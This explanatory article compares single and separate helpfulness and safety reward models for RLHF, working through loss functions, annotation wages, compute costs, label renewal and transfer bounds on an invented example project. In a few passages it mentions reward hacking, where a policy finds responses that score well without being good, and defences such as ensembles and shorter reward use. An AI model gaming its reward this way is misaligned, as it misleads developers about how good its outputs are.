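# One reward model or several: compute, annotation cost and data efficiency

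## What reward models do and what has to be paid for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF suits qualities that people recognise but struggle to write as rules. Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps in the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

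The language model being trained is called the policy. Developers usually want the policy to be both helpful and safe, but these aims can conflict. For example, complete bomb-making instructions would help the person who asked for them but would be unsafe. A developer can train one reward model on a mixture of helpfulness and safety data, or train a separate reward model for each aim. The choice affects how many human labels and how much computation and memory the developer needs. It may also affect how much a reward model learns from a small safety dataset, because a model trained on the mixture also gets the large helpfulness dataset.

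### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons. For one comparison, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The annotator never gives either response a number, so the developer needs a way to get from "A is better than B" to a score for each. The usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring A depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

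$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a probability near 0 or 1. The reward model supplies the values of $r$. For each comparison it scores both responses, and the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is the negative logarithm of the probability that those scores gave to the annotator's actual choice:

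$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators would pick A 73 times in 100. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. In both cases training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, but the gradient on each score has size 0.73 when the prediction was wrong and only 0.27 when it was right. Developers typically go through the dataset once. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) found in *Llama 2*, Meta's report on a family of open models, that longer training could lead to overfitting. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this recipe as the standard one.

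Only the gap enters the loss, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A developer could even add a different constant for each prompt, since no comparison sets responses to different prompts against each other. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no natural zero. With a single reward model this rarely matters. With two it does, because a helpfulness score of 3 and a safety score of 3 have nothing in common, and neither number tells the developer whether the response is good enough. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave their safety score a zero by adding a second term to the loss. The term uses pointwise labels, each of which marks a single response as safe or unsafe, and it pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. (They call the result a cost model, because higher is worse.)

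A scalar reward model is an ordinary language model with its last layer replaced. The backbone, which is most of the network, turns text into features. In place of the layer that predicts the next word, a small head turns the features at the end of the response into one number. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the head has only a few thousand weights, so the backbone accounts for nearly all of the compute.

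### How the score trains the policy

*WeChat-YATT* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training library from Tencent, divides the reinforcement learning loop into four stages. First, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. Second, one or more reward models score them. Third, the system computes supporting quantities, including each response's probability under the policy and under a frozen reference copy of it. Fourth, it updates the policy's weights, and the next batch begins.

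A score on its own does not tell the training program whether to encourage a response, since 1.5 may be a good score for one prompt and a poor one for another. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, solved this by having the policy write a group of responses to the same prompt and measuring each score against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

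If eight responses score 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The two best responses get an advantage of +1.41, the two worst get −1.41, and the four in the middle get zero. The update makes the best two more probable and the worst two less probable, while a penalty keeps the policy from drifting far from the reference copy.

Subtracting each prompt's mean score removes the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves in that prompt's scores, but it doesn't change their scale. If a developer adds a helpfulness score that varies over six points to a safety score that varies over one, the sum mostly reflects helpfulness, so adding scores requires choosing weights for them.

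Some pipelines skip the advantage calculation. They sample several responses and train the policy on the one with the highest score, so they still have to score every response.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a pooled reward model, which has one backbone and one head, is trained on helpfulness and safety data together, and outputs one score. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this design at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, then trained reward models on the mixture.

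A developer can instead train two separate reward models, each with its own backbone. Touvron and colleagues did so because helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off, which makes it hard for one model to do well on both. Dai and colleagues wanted annotators to judge each quality without being confused by the tension between the two, and they wanted to adjust the balance between them during policy training.

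Separate reward models can be used in two ways, and their costs differ. In one arrangement, every model scores the same response and a formula combines the scores. OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores each response to a safety-related prompt for helpfulness and for safety, and a safety score of zero makes the whole reward zero, however helpful the response is. In the other, each prompt belongs to one objective and only that objective's model scores the responses. *DeepSeek-R1* assigns general prompts to a helpfulness set or a safety set in this way. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta did the same with three reward models in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), where the third model predicted whether users would react to a response with a heart emoji. They found it important that each model scored the kind of prompts it had been trained on.

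A third design uses one backbone with either two heads, which each produce a score, or two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the backbone's behaviour. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, built a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness on a single backbone of 7 billion parameters. Two heads can score a response from the same pass through the backbone, but two adapters generally need a pass each because each adapter changes the features the backbone produces.

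The last design uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgement before giving its score. One such model can serve several objectives if the developer changes its instructions. The model in *RewardAnything* (2025) takes a written principle along with the prompt and the responses, and scores the responses by that principle, even if it wasn't trained on it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) includes stricter instructions that name one criterion, forbid the use of any other, and ask the model to give a reason in one or two sentences and then choose between two responses. Developers can add a criterion without training another model, but the model has to generate text for every judgement.

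An ensemble consists of several reward models for the same objective, so none of these designs is one, although two separate reward models need much the same hardware as an ensemble of two. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats ensembles as a defence against reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward heads trained on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons, over one frozen backbone, still gave noticeably different scores to the same response. Those differences are error, since all ten heads estimate the same quantity, and averaging reduces it. When a helpfulness model and a safety model score a response differently, they may both be right, and averaging their scores sets a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. A developer who wants an ensemble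 of three models for each of two objectives pays for six models.

### What the developer pays for

The costs fall under five headings, and they do not all respond to the same decision.

| Cost | Grows with the amount of data? | Grows with the number of models? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Yes, with each judgement an annotator makes | No |
| Reward-model training | Yes, with each comparison the model reads | Only where several models train on the same data |
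| Memory | No | Yes, with each backbone |
| Scoring time | With the responses the policy writes, whatever the number of labels | Yes, if every model reads every response |
| Renewal | Yes, with each new round of labels | With the number of models the developer retrains |

Annotation cost depends on how many questions annotators answer. The same comparisons can train one reward model or two, so the cost rises only when a developer wants both judgements on every pair, as Dai and colleagues did. Splitting a dataset between two models takes about as much training compute as training one model of the same size on all of it. In practice, the two models' datasets usually overlap. Each of the two models in *Llama 2* also trained on some data for the other's objective, and training both models on the same comparison takes twice the compute.

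A second backbone immediately increases memory use. A developer can give each model its own processors or have the models take turns on shared ones, which requires less memory but adds waiting time. Wu and colleagues put a single swap of a 32-billion-parameter model at between 20 seconds and a minute, which is short compared with the tens of minutes that generation and training take, unless swaps are frequent.

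Scoring time depends on how much text each reward model processes, and the helpfulness and safety models don't have to score the same text. *DeepSeek-R1* is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before its answer. Its helpfulness model scores only the final summary, while its safety model scores the working as well.

Reward models need to be retrained as the policy changes. After enough updates, the policy writes responses unlike any in the comparisons used to train the reward model, and the scores become less reliable. For this reason, Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons in weekly batches, using recent versions of the policy. Bai and colleagues updated both their reward models and policies about once a week. Each round requires new labels and new training. With separate models, a developer who discovers a new kind of harmful request can retrain the safety model and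 leave the helpfulness model alone. Changing a pooled model could damage both kinds of judgement, so the developer needs to check both. Developers can also use the reward model less. DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had seen reward hacking when it used them for longer.

Tuning also takes compute, and the amount depends on how many settings a developer tries. Testing one weighting of two scores takes a whole reinforcement learning run. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weightings as a baseline for their own method, and a single run at the scale of Han and colleagues occupied 256 H100 processors for one to two days. Pooling the data still requires tuning, because the developer has to choose the proportion of helpfulness to safety data.

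### The running example

To put these costs on one scale, take an invented project with the following dimensions:

- a policy of 32 billion parameters
- scalar reward models of 8 billion parameters each
- 100,000 helpfulness comparisons and 10,000 safety comparisons
- 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, each with 512 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, or 4.096 million responses in all
- 200 tokens (word pieces) per prompt and 600 per response

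The reward model's size is realistic but modest. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open training recipe, used a ready-made reward model of 8 billion parameters and so paid for no new preference labels. Separate reward models can differ in size. Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with a helpfulness model of the same size and a safety model of 8 billion. Eight responses per prompt matches the setting in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), and *DeepSeek-R1* used sixteen.

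The 800 tokens that a reward model reads per response almost exactly match the average in Meta's comparison data for *Llama 2*. They would be far too few for a reasoning model, whose responses can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

The safety dataset is deliberately small, and the ten-to-one ratio is more lopsided than in some real projects. Anthropic's public datasets hold about 122,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. DeepSeek-AI had more safety data than helpfulness data, with 106,000 pointwise safety labels and 66,000 helpfulness pairs.

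Training once on each of the 110,000 comparisons means processing 220,000 responses, two per comparison. A reward model that scores everything the policy generates processes nearly nineteen times as many.

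## Collecting helpfulness and safety labels

Developers can collect separate helpfulness and safety labels in two ways. They can have annotators judge helpfulness on one set of prompts and safety on another, as Anthropic did for its 2022 assistant and Meta did for Llama 2. Or they can have annotators judge every pair of responses twice, once for each quality. Dai and colleagues at Peking University labelled their data this way. Two larger datasets from the same university, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), were labelled the same way.

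The number of judgements per pair doubles only if each pair is judged twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety. But judgements are just part of the labelling work, and some of the other steps double whether or not each pair is judged twice.

### From prompts to checked labels

Safety labelling starts with prompts that might draw an unsafe response, and ordinary requests rarely do. Meta had its annotators write their own prompts and, for safety, instructed them to concentrate on adversarial ones. Dai and colleagues collected labels in three rounds, each with about 1,500 prompts unrelated to safety and roughly 3,400 to 4,000 related to it. From the second round on, their researchers also attacked the latest model themselves (red-teaming) and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, working from safety guidelines and 30 examples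 for each of 19 kinds of harm.

Judging each pair of responses for both helpfulness and safety takes one set of prompts, whereas labeling the two objectives on different prompts takes two, but the single set has to suit both objectives. BeaverTails contains only red-teaming prompts, so its helpfulness labels mostly compare answers to harmful questions, where a detailed recipe for an illegal drug counts as more helpful than a vague one. A reward model probably learns little from those comparisons about what makes a good answer to a question about spreadsheets.

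Both arrangements need two sets of guidelines. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness guidelines put accuracy first, then the amount of relevant information, then whether the response followed the instructions. The safety guidelines list 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. Dai and colleagues learned from their annotation team that annotators could struggle with the artificial split between helpfulness and harmlessness, so they wrote one guide on recognising harms and another on ranking the two qualities independently.

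Annotators then have to learn the guidelines. Dai and colleagues' labelling company tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers. These annotators earned an estimated average of between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour. Ji, Hong and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators at $8.02 to $9.07 an hour. They instructed annotators to set aside questions that needed expert knowledge of coding, finance or physics, so the dataset is of little use for those subjects. If each objective had its own prompts, a developer could hire specialists for one and generalists for the other.

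The label format also affects the cost. For Llama 2, annotators compared two responses and said how strongly they preferred one, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Dai and colleagues instead collected between three and six responses per prompt. Ranking $k$ responses yields

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, so three responses give three comparisons and six give fifteen. Rankings produce more comparisons for the same amount of reading, but the comparisons cover fewer prompts. Meta chose pairs mainly because it wanted as many different prompts as possible.

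Annotators can also label responses one at a time. In BeaverTails, they first checked each response for 14 kinds of harm and marked it safe only if they found none. They then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, placing every safe response above every unsafe one in the harmlessness ranking. Meta collected a similar safe-or-unsafe label when gathering safety data, but not when gathering helpfulness data.

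Finally, someone has to check the labels. Dai and colleagues' labelling company reviewed each batch, and the researchers then examined at least a tenth of it, accepting the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels they examined. The inspection team became the main bottleneck in BeaverTails, so for PKU-SafeRLHF the same group had GPT-4 inspect 20% of the labels before human inspectors looked at a smaller sample.

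| Step | Different prompts for each objective | Same pair judged twice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Two sets | One set |
| Guidelines | Two | Two |
| Annotator training | One guide each, if the teams are separate | Both guides for everyone |
| Judgements per pair | One | Two |
| Quality checks | One judgement per sampled pair | Two judgements per sampled pair |

### Whether separate judgements are better

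The argument for judging each pair twice is that annotators asked for an overall verdict must weigh helpfulness against safety themselves, and they do so differently. Dai and colleagues tested this by asking annotators for a single overall preference on the responses from their first round. Annotators agreed with one another on 61.65% of the overall preferences, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. The researchers also approved at least 90% of the separate labels they inspected, but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

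Agreement of 50% is what coin flips would produce, so these differences matter more than they seem to. Suppose each annotator picks the truly better response with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If annotators make errors independently, agreement of 61.65% implies that they are wrong about 26% of the time. For the separate judgements, the error rate is about 19% on helpfulness and 21% on safety. Real errors aren't independent, since some pairs are hard for everyone, so these figures only roughly indicate how much cleaner the separate labels may be.

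Other projects may not see the same benefit. In the full BeaverTails dataset, annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately but agreed only 62.39% of the time on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the rate Dai and colleagues got for overall preferences. The responses and labelling procedure were different, so this doesn't overturn their result, but it does mean that the choice of responses and annotators can affect agreement as much as separating the objectives does.

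Better agreement is only useful if it leads to a better policy. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF both trained policies on the two kinds of label, starting from versions of Alpaca, small open models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained policy won against its starting model.

| Starting model | Overall label: helpfulness | Separate labels: helpfulness | Overall label: harmlessness | Separate labels: harmlessness |
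|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B (BeaverTails) | 65.1% | 85.6% | 68.6% | 82.6% |
| Alpaca1 (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Ji, Liu and colleagues ran their experiment on the smaller release of BeaverTails, which has about 30,000 pairs, and GPT-4 judged the results. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset has 166,800 preference pairs, and annotators labelled the same pairs for both helpfulness and safety. Separate labels did better every time, by 14 to 21 points on BeaverTails and by 0.4 to 6 points on PKU-SafeRLHF.

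Unfortunately, the training algorithm changed along with the labels in both. The policies with overall labels used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a single reward. Those with separate labels used a version of PPO that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ is the cost (the safety score, with higher meaning worse) and $\lambda$ is the weight on safety. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the policy's average cost is above a limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Dai and colleagues' own comparison has the same problem. They found that overall labels with ordinary PPO improved helpfulness well but harmlessness much less than their full method did.

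Some of the gain does come from the algorithm. When Dai and colleagues kept the separate labels but fixed the weight on safety, none of the seven weights they tried matched the adjustable one. BeaverTails (Ji, Liu and colleagues) kept the separate helpfulness labels and the adjustable weight, but replaced the safety comparisons with 14 classifiers, one for each kind of harm. The better of two versions had win rates of 74.0% on helpfulness and 64.5% on harmlessness, and the harmlessness rate was lower than that of the policy trained on overall labels. So separating the objectives wasn't enough by itself, and the safety comparisons seem to have mattered a good deal.

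The separate arrangement also had twice as many preference judgements in each of these experiments. A fairer test would use the same algorithm for both arrangements and spend the same amount on each, by giving the overall-label policy more pairs. There is reasonable evidence that separate judgements contain fewer errors, but weaker evidence that they improve the finished policy enough to justify their cost.

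### Which safety pairs are worth labelling

Meta collected 1,418,091 helpfulness and safety comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. In the safety data, 18% of pairs had a safe response that annotators preferred to an unsafe one, 47% had two safe responses, and 35% had two unsafe ones. Meta left out pairs where the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

Mixed pairs, which have one safe and one unsafe response, may be the most useful. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a safety reward model partly on data from the Peking University group. Including pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses made the model worse on their test set. They read through these pairs and found that the two responses often hardly differed in safety, so the labels may have been mostly noise. They kept only the 51,166 mixed pairs.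 Their final model was trained on 113,593 comparisons from several sources. It chose correctly on 72.5% of Anthropic's harmlessness test, against 74.7% for Meta's safety model, which had roughly a million comparisons.

They did not report the size of the drop, and a test made up mainly of mixed pairs would favour a model trained on mixed pairs. Meta kept all three types, although its safety model was right on 94% of mixed pairs and fewer than 60% of the others. A model trained only on mixed pairs can't learn that a refusal with an explanation is better than a curt one, because none of those pairs compares two safe responses.

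Random comparisons are an expensive way to collect mixed pairs. With Meta's proportions, the 10,000 safety comparisons in the running example would include only 1,800 mixed pairs, and the developer would have to label about 55,600 pairs to get 10,000 mixed ones. Labeling single responses first is cheaper. If annotators label four responses to a prompt and find two safe and two unsafe, the developer has four mixed pairs and already knows that the safe response should win in each.

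These pointwise labels are also more consistent. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on 81.68% of safe-or-unsafe labels, about 20 percentage points more than for either kind of comparison. About 45% of the labels were "safe", and annotators guessing in those proportions would have agreed about 51% of the time, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

A developer can train a safety model on both comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels. Dai and colleagues trained one model on first-round comparisons alone and another that also learned from the labels. Adding the labels raised the share of test pairs ordered correctly from 69.5% to 74.5%. It also gave the scores a meaningful zero to use as a threshold, which the first model lacked. Accuracy at classifying responses as safe or unsafe rose from 55.4% to 95.6%.

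### Pricing the running example

The cost of labelling depends mostly on reading time. A pair in the running example is 1,400 tokens, or about 1,050 words. An annotator might take five minutes to read the pair and make one judgement, and one more minute to make a second. At $9 an hour, near the top of what the Peking University group's annotators earned, one judgement would cost $0.75 and two by the same annotator would cost $0.90.

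| Arrangement | Preference judgements | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| One overall judgement on every pair | 110,000 | $82,500 |
| Helpfulness on 100,000 pairs, safety on 10,000 others | 110,000 | $82,500 |
| The same, with both judgements on the 10,000 safety pairs | 120,000 | $84,000 |
| Both judgements on every pair, by the same annotator | 220,000 | $99,000 |
| Both judgements on every pair, by different annotators | 220,000 | $165,000 |

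Judging every pair for both helpfulness and safety doubles the number of judgements but raises wages by only 20% if the same annotator makes both, because they read the pair only once. But most of the additional safety judgements would be of little use, since they would compare safe answers to ordinary requests. Collecting both judgements on the safety pairs alone costs just $1,500 more than using separate prompts. It adds helpfulness judgements of refusals and partial answers to the helpfulness model's training data, which might otherwise contain none.

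The figures in the table cover only wages. A labelling company also charges for recruitment, management and profit, and checking a tenth of the judgements adds roughly a tenth to the annotators' time. At $27 an hour, every figure would triple.

Having several people label the same item can cost much more than collecting separate helpfulness and safety judgements. The larger BeaverTails release averages 3.34 annotations per response, each from a different person. If three people judged every pair in the running example, the cost would rise from $82,500 to $247,500. A developer should therefore decide how many people need to judge each pair before deciding whether to collect one judgement or two from each person.

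Specialists have a similar effect. If the safety pairs concern chemistry or computer security and need experts at $90 an hour, each judgement costs $7.50, and the 10,000 safety comparisons cost $75,000, as much as the 100,000 helpfulness comparisons. A small safety dataset can therefore be expensive, and learning more from each safety label would save the most money in this situation.

### Cheaper labels

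Language models can make many of these judgements instead of people. For DeepSeek-R1, an earlier DeepSeek model compared pairs of responses for helpfulness. The developers ran each comparison four times, randomly changing which response came first because models can favour a response for its position. They averaged the four results, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made sure the preferred responses weren't longer overall than the rejected ones. They produced all 66,000 of their helpfulness pairs this way, without human comparisons.

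In the running example, a judging model might read 2,000 tokens per comparison, including the instructions. Reading all 110,000 pairs four times would then take 880 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this costs $880, about 1% of the human wage bill. At ten times that price, it costs $8,800. Asking for both judgements on every pair would double a very small cost, so AI labels largely remove the financial argument against separate judgements.

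It is harder to tell whether the labels are good enough. In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, and the human annotators agreed with them 83.8% of the time. But the annotators had seen GPT-4's suggested labels and reasoning before deciding, so the two figures aren't independent. An AI judge can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and taking more samples from it won't reveal the mistake.

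Safety suits AI labelling better than helpfulness in one respect, because developers can write much of it down as rules. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 draft 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. Scoring two responses on every rule would take 200 scores per pair, and most of the rules would be irrelevant, so they trained a classifier to choose five rules for each pair, based on how relevant the rules were to the prompt and how much the two responses differed on them. A language model scores both responses on those five rules, which takes 10 scores, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one. Anthropic's Constitutional AI instead picked rules at random, according to Li and colleagues. In January 2025 their 8-billion-parameter reward model had the best safety score on the leaderboard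 of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

Rules vary a lot in how well they match human judgement. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model score about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules and compared the results with human preferences. Rules whose scores were spread evenly across the scale were the worst at predicting which response people had preferred. The correlation between a rule's accuracy and the evenness of its scores (measured as entropy, $H$) was −0.93. They gave each rule a weight proportional to

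$$e^{-H/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ controls how heavily uneven scores count. A developer can calculate these weights without any human labels, so the method offers a free way to find rules that aren't working. Ten rules is a small sample, though, and a rule that nearly always gives the same score would also get a high weight, whether or not it was useful.

A developer can also label fewer examples. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, or BFPO (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025), improved the safety of an open chat model, Zephyr-7B-beta, with 1,500 red-teaming prompts and no new human labels. The researchers started with 9,000 harmful prompts from the Peking University group's data and had Zephyr write two responses to each. A classifier identified the harmful responses. For each prompt that had produced one, a ranking model selected the more helpful of the two responses.

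BFPO then combines the labels into one target for each pair. Let $s_h$ be 1 if the more helpful response is safe and 0 if it isn't, and let $s_l$ be the same for the less helpful one. With the constant that Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments, the target before scaling is

$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}s_h - \tfrac{1}{2}s_l - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
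|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A positive target moves the policy towards the more helpful response, and a negative target towards the less helpful one. If both responses are unsafe, for instance, the policy learns to favour the one that would be less use to someone planning harm. One helpfulness comparison and a safe-or-unsafe label for each response are therefore enough to rank a pair on both objectives, so annotators never have to compare the responses for safety.

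On tests designed to provoke harm, the share of Zephyr's responses judged harmless rose from 62.9% to 88.8%, and its score on a helpfulness benchmark rose slightly. However, the same classifier labelled the training data and graded those tests, so part of the improvement may reflect that classifier's particular judgements. BFPO also trains the policy directly, without a reward model, so the result doesn't show that 1,500 examples would be enough to train a safety reward model. "No human labels" applies only to the new data, since people had already assembled the harmful prompts.

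### Renewing the labels

Labels go out of date as the policy improves, and Dai and colleagues' three rounds give an unusually clear record of how.

| Round | Both responses safe | One safe, one unsafe | Both responses unsafe | Pairs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9% | 15.4% | 43.7% | 31,335 |
| 2 | 61.5% | 17.7% | 20.8% | 30,523 |
| 3 | 83.0% | 11.1% | 5.9% | 33,300 |

The first policy often gave two unsafe answers to the same prompt, but by the third round this was rare. The prompts had also changed, and the policy could already handle a larger share of them safely. Training a safety model only on first-round data would have given it mostly blatant failures and few examples of the subtler ones that remained. The remaining failures were also harder to recognise. The safety model trained in the first round classified 95.6% of test responses correctly, compared with about 85% for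 the models from the next two rounds.

Useful labels also become more expensive to collect in later rounds. Dai and colleagues had to label about 6.5 pairs for every mixed pair in the first round and 9 in the third, even though their researchers were looking for new weaknesses. Similarly, as Meta's Llama 2 models improved, annotators increasingly found the two responses almost equally good. The conversations also grew from an average of 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, so each comparison required nearly twice as much reading. Old labels keep some of their value, and Meta trained its final reward models on earlier batches as well as recent ones.

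A developer can renew the safety labels alone. If helpfulness and safety labels are collected on separate prompts, another 10,000 safety comparisons in the running example would cost $7,500, compared with $82,500 for a complete new set. Developers who normally collect both judgements on each pair can also leave out helpfulness for a round, but they save only $1,500 on 10,000 pairs because annotators still have to read each pair.

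Collecting new safety labels alone works less well as a permanent routine, because safety training also changes how the policy answers ordinary requests. A policy that has learned to refuse more often will produce refusals of a kind that is rare in the helpfulness model's training data, and only new helpfulness labels can correct that model's scores for them.

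## How a small safety dataset can gain from helpfulness data

The developer in the running example has 100,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 10,000 safety comparisons. If a reward model could learn something about safety from the helpfulness data, the developer would need fewer safety comparisons. Researchers call this "transfer".

### Features that both objectives need

Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. To judge whether a response is helpful, a reward model needs features that capture what the user asked, whether the response answers it, and whether the facts are right. To judge safety, it needs most of the same features, plus some that capture whether the answer could help someone cause harm. If a response misreads a request for a poison as a request for something harmless, that mistake makes the response both unhelpful and safe.

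Ten thousand comparisons is a reasonable number for fitting a head with 4,096 weights, but very few for fine-tuning a backbone with 8 billion. The backbone could learn from the plentiful helpfulness data, so the scarce safety data would only be needed to fit the head.

A pooled reward model and two heads on one backbone both share features in this way. The developer can also train a model on helpfulness first, copy it, and continue training the copy on safety data. This produces separate reward models that still share what was learned from the helpfulness data.

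Two separate reward models already have a lot in common, because they aren't trained from scratch. Touvron and colleagues started both of theirs from checkpoints (saved copies) of their chat model, so each began with what the chat model had learned. Training on helpfulness labels can improve the safety model only if it adds features the checkpoint lacked or makes existing features easier to use for the head, the part of the model that outputs the score.

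A chat checkpoint may already have learned a good deal about safety. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how strongly language models favour harmless tasks over harmful ones. The preference was small or close to zero in base models, which have only learned to predict text. It emerged in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant, and was stronger in larger models. The study examined the text that models predict, not reward scores. Still, a safety reward model that starts from a chat checkpoint probably has less to gain from helpfulness labels than one that starts from a base model. Experiments on base models may therefore overstate the benefit for most developers.

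### How many labels sharing could save

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, worked out the saving for a simple linear model. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers. The correct output depends on only $k$ combinations of those numbers, which are the same for every task, although each task weighs them differently. The learner uses $N$ examples from other tasks to find the $k$ combinations. It then freezes them and uses $n$ examples of the new task to fit $k$ weights. The error is the average squared gap between the learned predictions and the best possible ones, and it scales roughly as

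$$\frac{kd}{N} + \frac{k}{n}$$

A learner that ignores the other tasks has to fit all $d$ weights with $n$ examples, so its error scales as

$$\frac{d}{n}$$

The term $kd/N$ is the error from learning $k$ combinations with $d$ weights each, and $k/n$ is the error from learning how to weight those combinations for the new task.

In the running example, let $d = 4{,}096$ be the number of features that the pretrained backbone outputs for a response, and suppose that judgements of quality depend on $k = 5$ combinations of them. With $N = 100{,}000$ helpfulness comparisons and $n = 10{,}000$ safety comparisons, sharing gives

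$$\frac{5 \times 4{,}096}{100{,}000} + \frac{5}{10{,}000} \approx 0.205$$

and learning safety alone gives $4{,}096 / 10{,}000 \approx 0.41$. Sharing halves the error. A safety model learning alone would need about 20,000 comparisons to do as well, so the helpfulness data is worth another 10,000 safety comparisons. At the wages assumed for the running example, those would cost $7,500 from ordinary annotators or $75,000 from experts.

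The saving depends heavily on how many safety labels the developer already has.

| Safety comparisons | Error when learned alone | Error with features from 100,000 helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.10 | 0.210 |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.206 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.205 |
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 0.205 |
| 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.205 |

With shared features, going from 1,000 safety comparisons to 10,000 hardly changes the error, since nearly all of the error comes from learning the features. By 20,000 comparisons the advantage of sharing is gone, and by 50,000 the frozen features are a handicap, which a developer could avoid by continuing to train the backbone on the safety data. A project like *DeepSeek-R1*, with 106,000 safety labels, would have little reason to expect a gain.

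In this formula, sharing helps when $N$ is more than about $k$ times $n$. The running example has ten times as much helpfulness data as safety data, so sharing helps if $k$ is below 10 and hurts if $k$ is 20. Nobody knows the value of $k$ for a real reward model, or whether a single number is enough.

The formula also leaves out constants and a logarithm. Restoring the logarithm makes the first term about nine times larger in the running example if the helpfulness data covers ten tasks, and the guarantee becomes weaker than the one for learning alone. Sharing may still work, because both guarantees are upper limits on the error and the actual error may be far lower.

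Reward models also learn from comparisons, which are closer to yes-or-no answers than to the numerical outputs in this model. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, proved a version for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of features through the same function $\sigma$ as the Bradley-Terry model. In the same notation, with $t$ source tasks and a number $\nu$ that measures their diversity, their limit on the error scales as

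$$\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{\frac{dk^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{kt}{N}}\right) + \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

compared with $\sqrt{d/n}$ for learning alone. With ten source tasks and $\nu$ set to a generous 1, the running example gives about 1.06 for sharing and 0.64 for learning alone. The developer would need roughly 280,000 helpfulness comparisons to break even.

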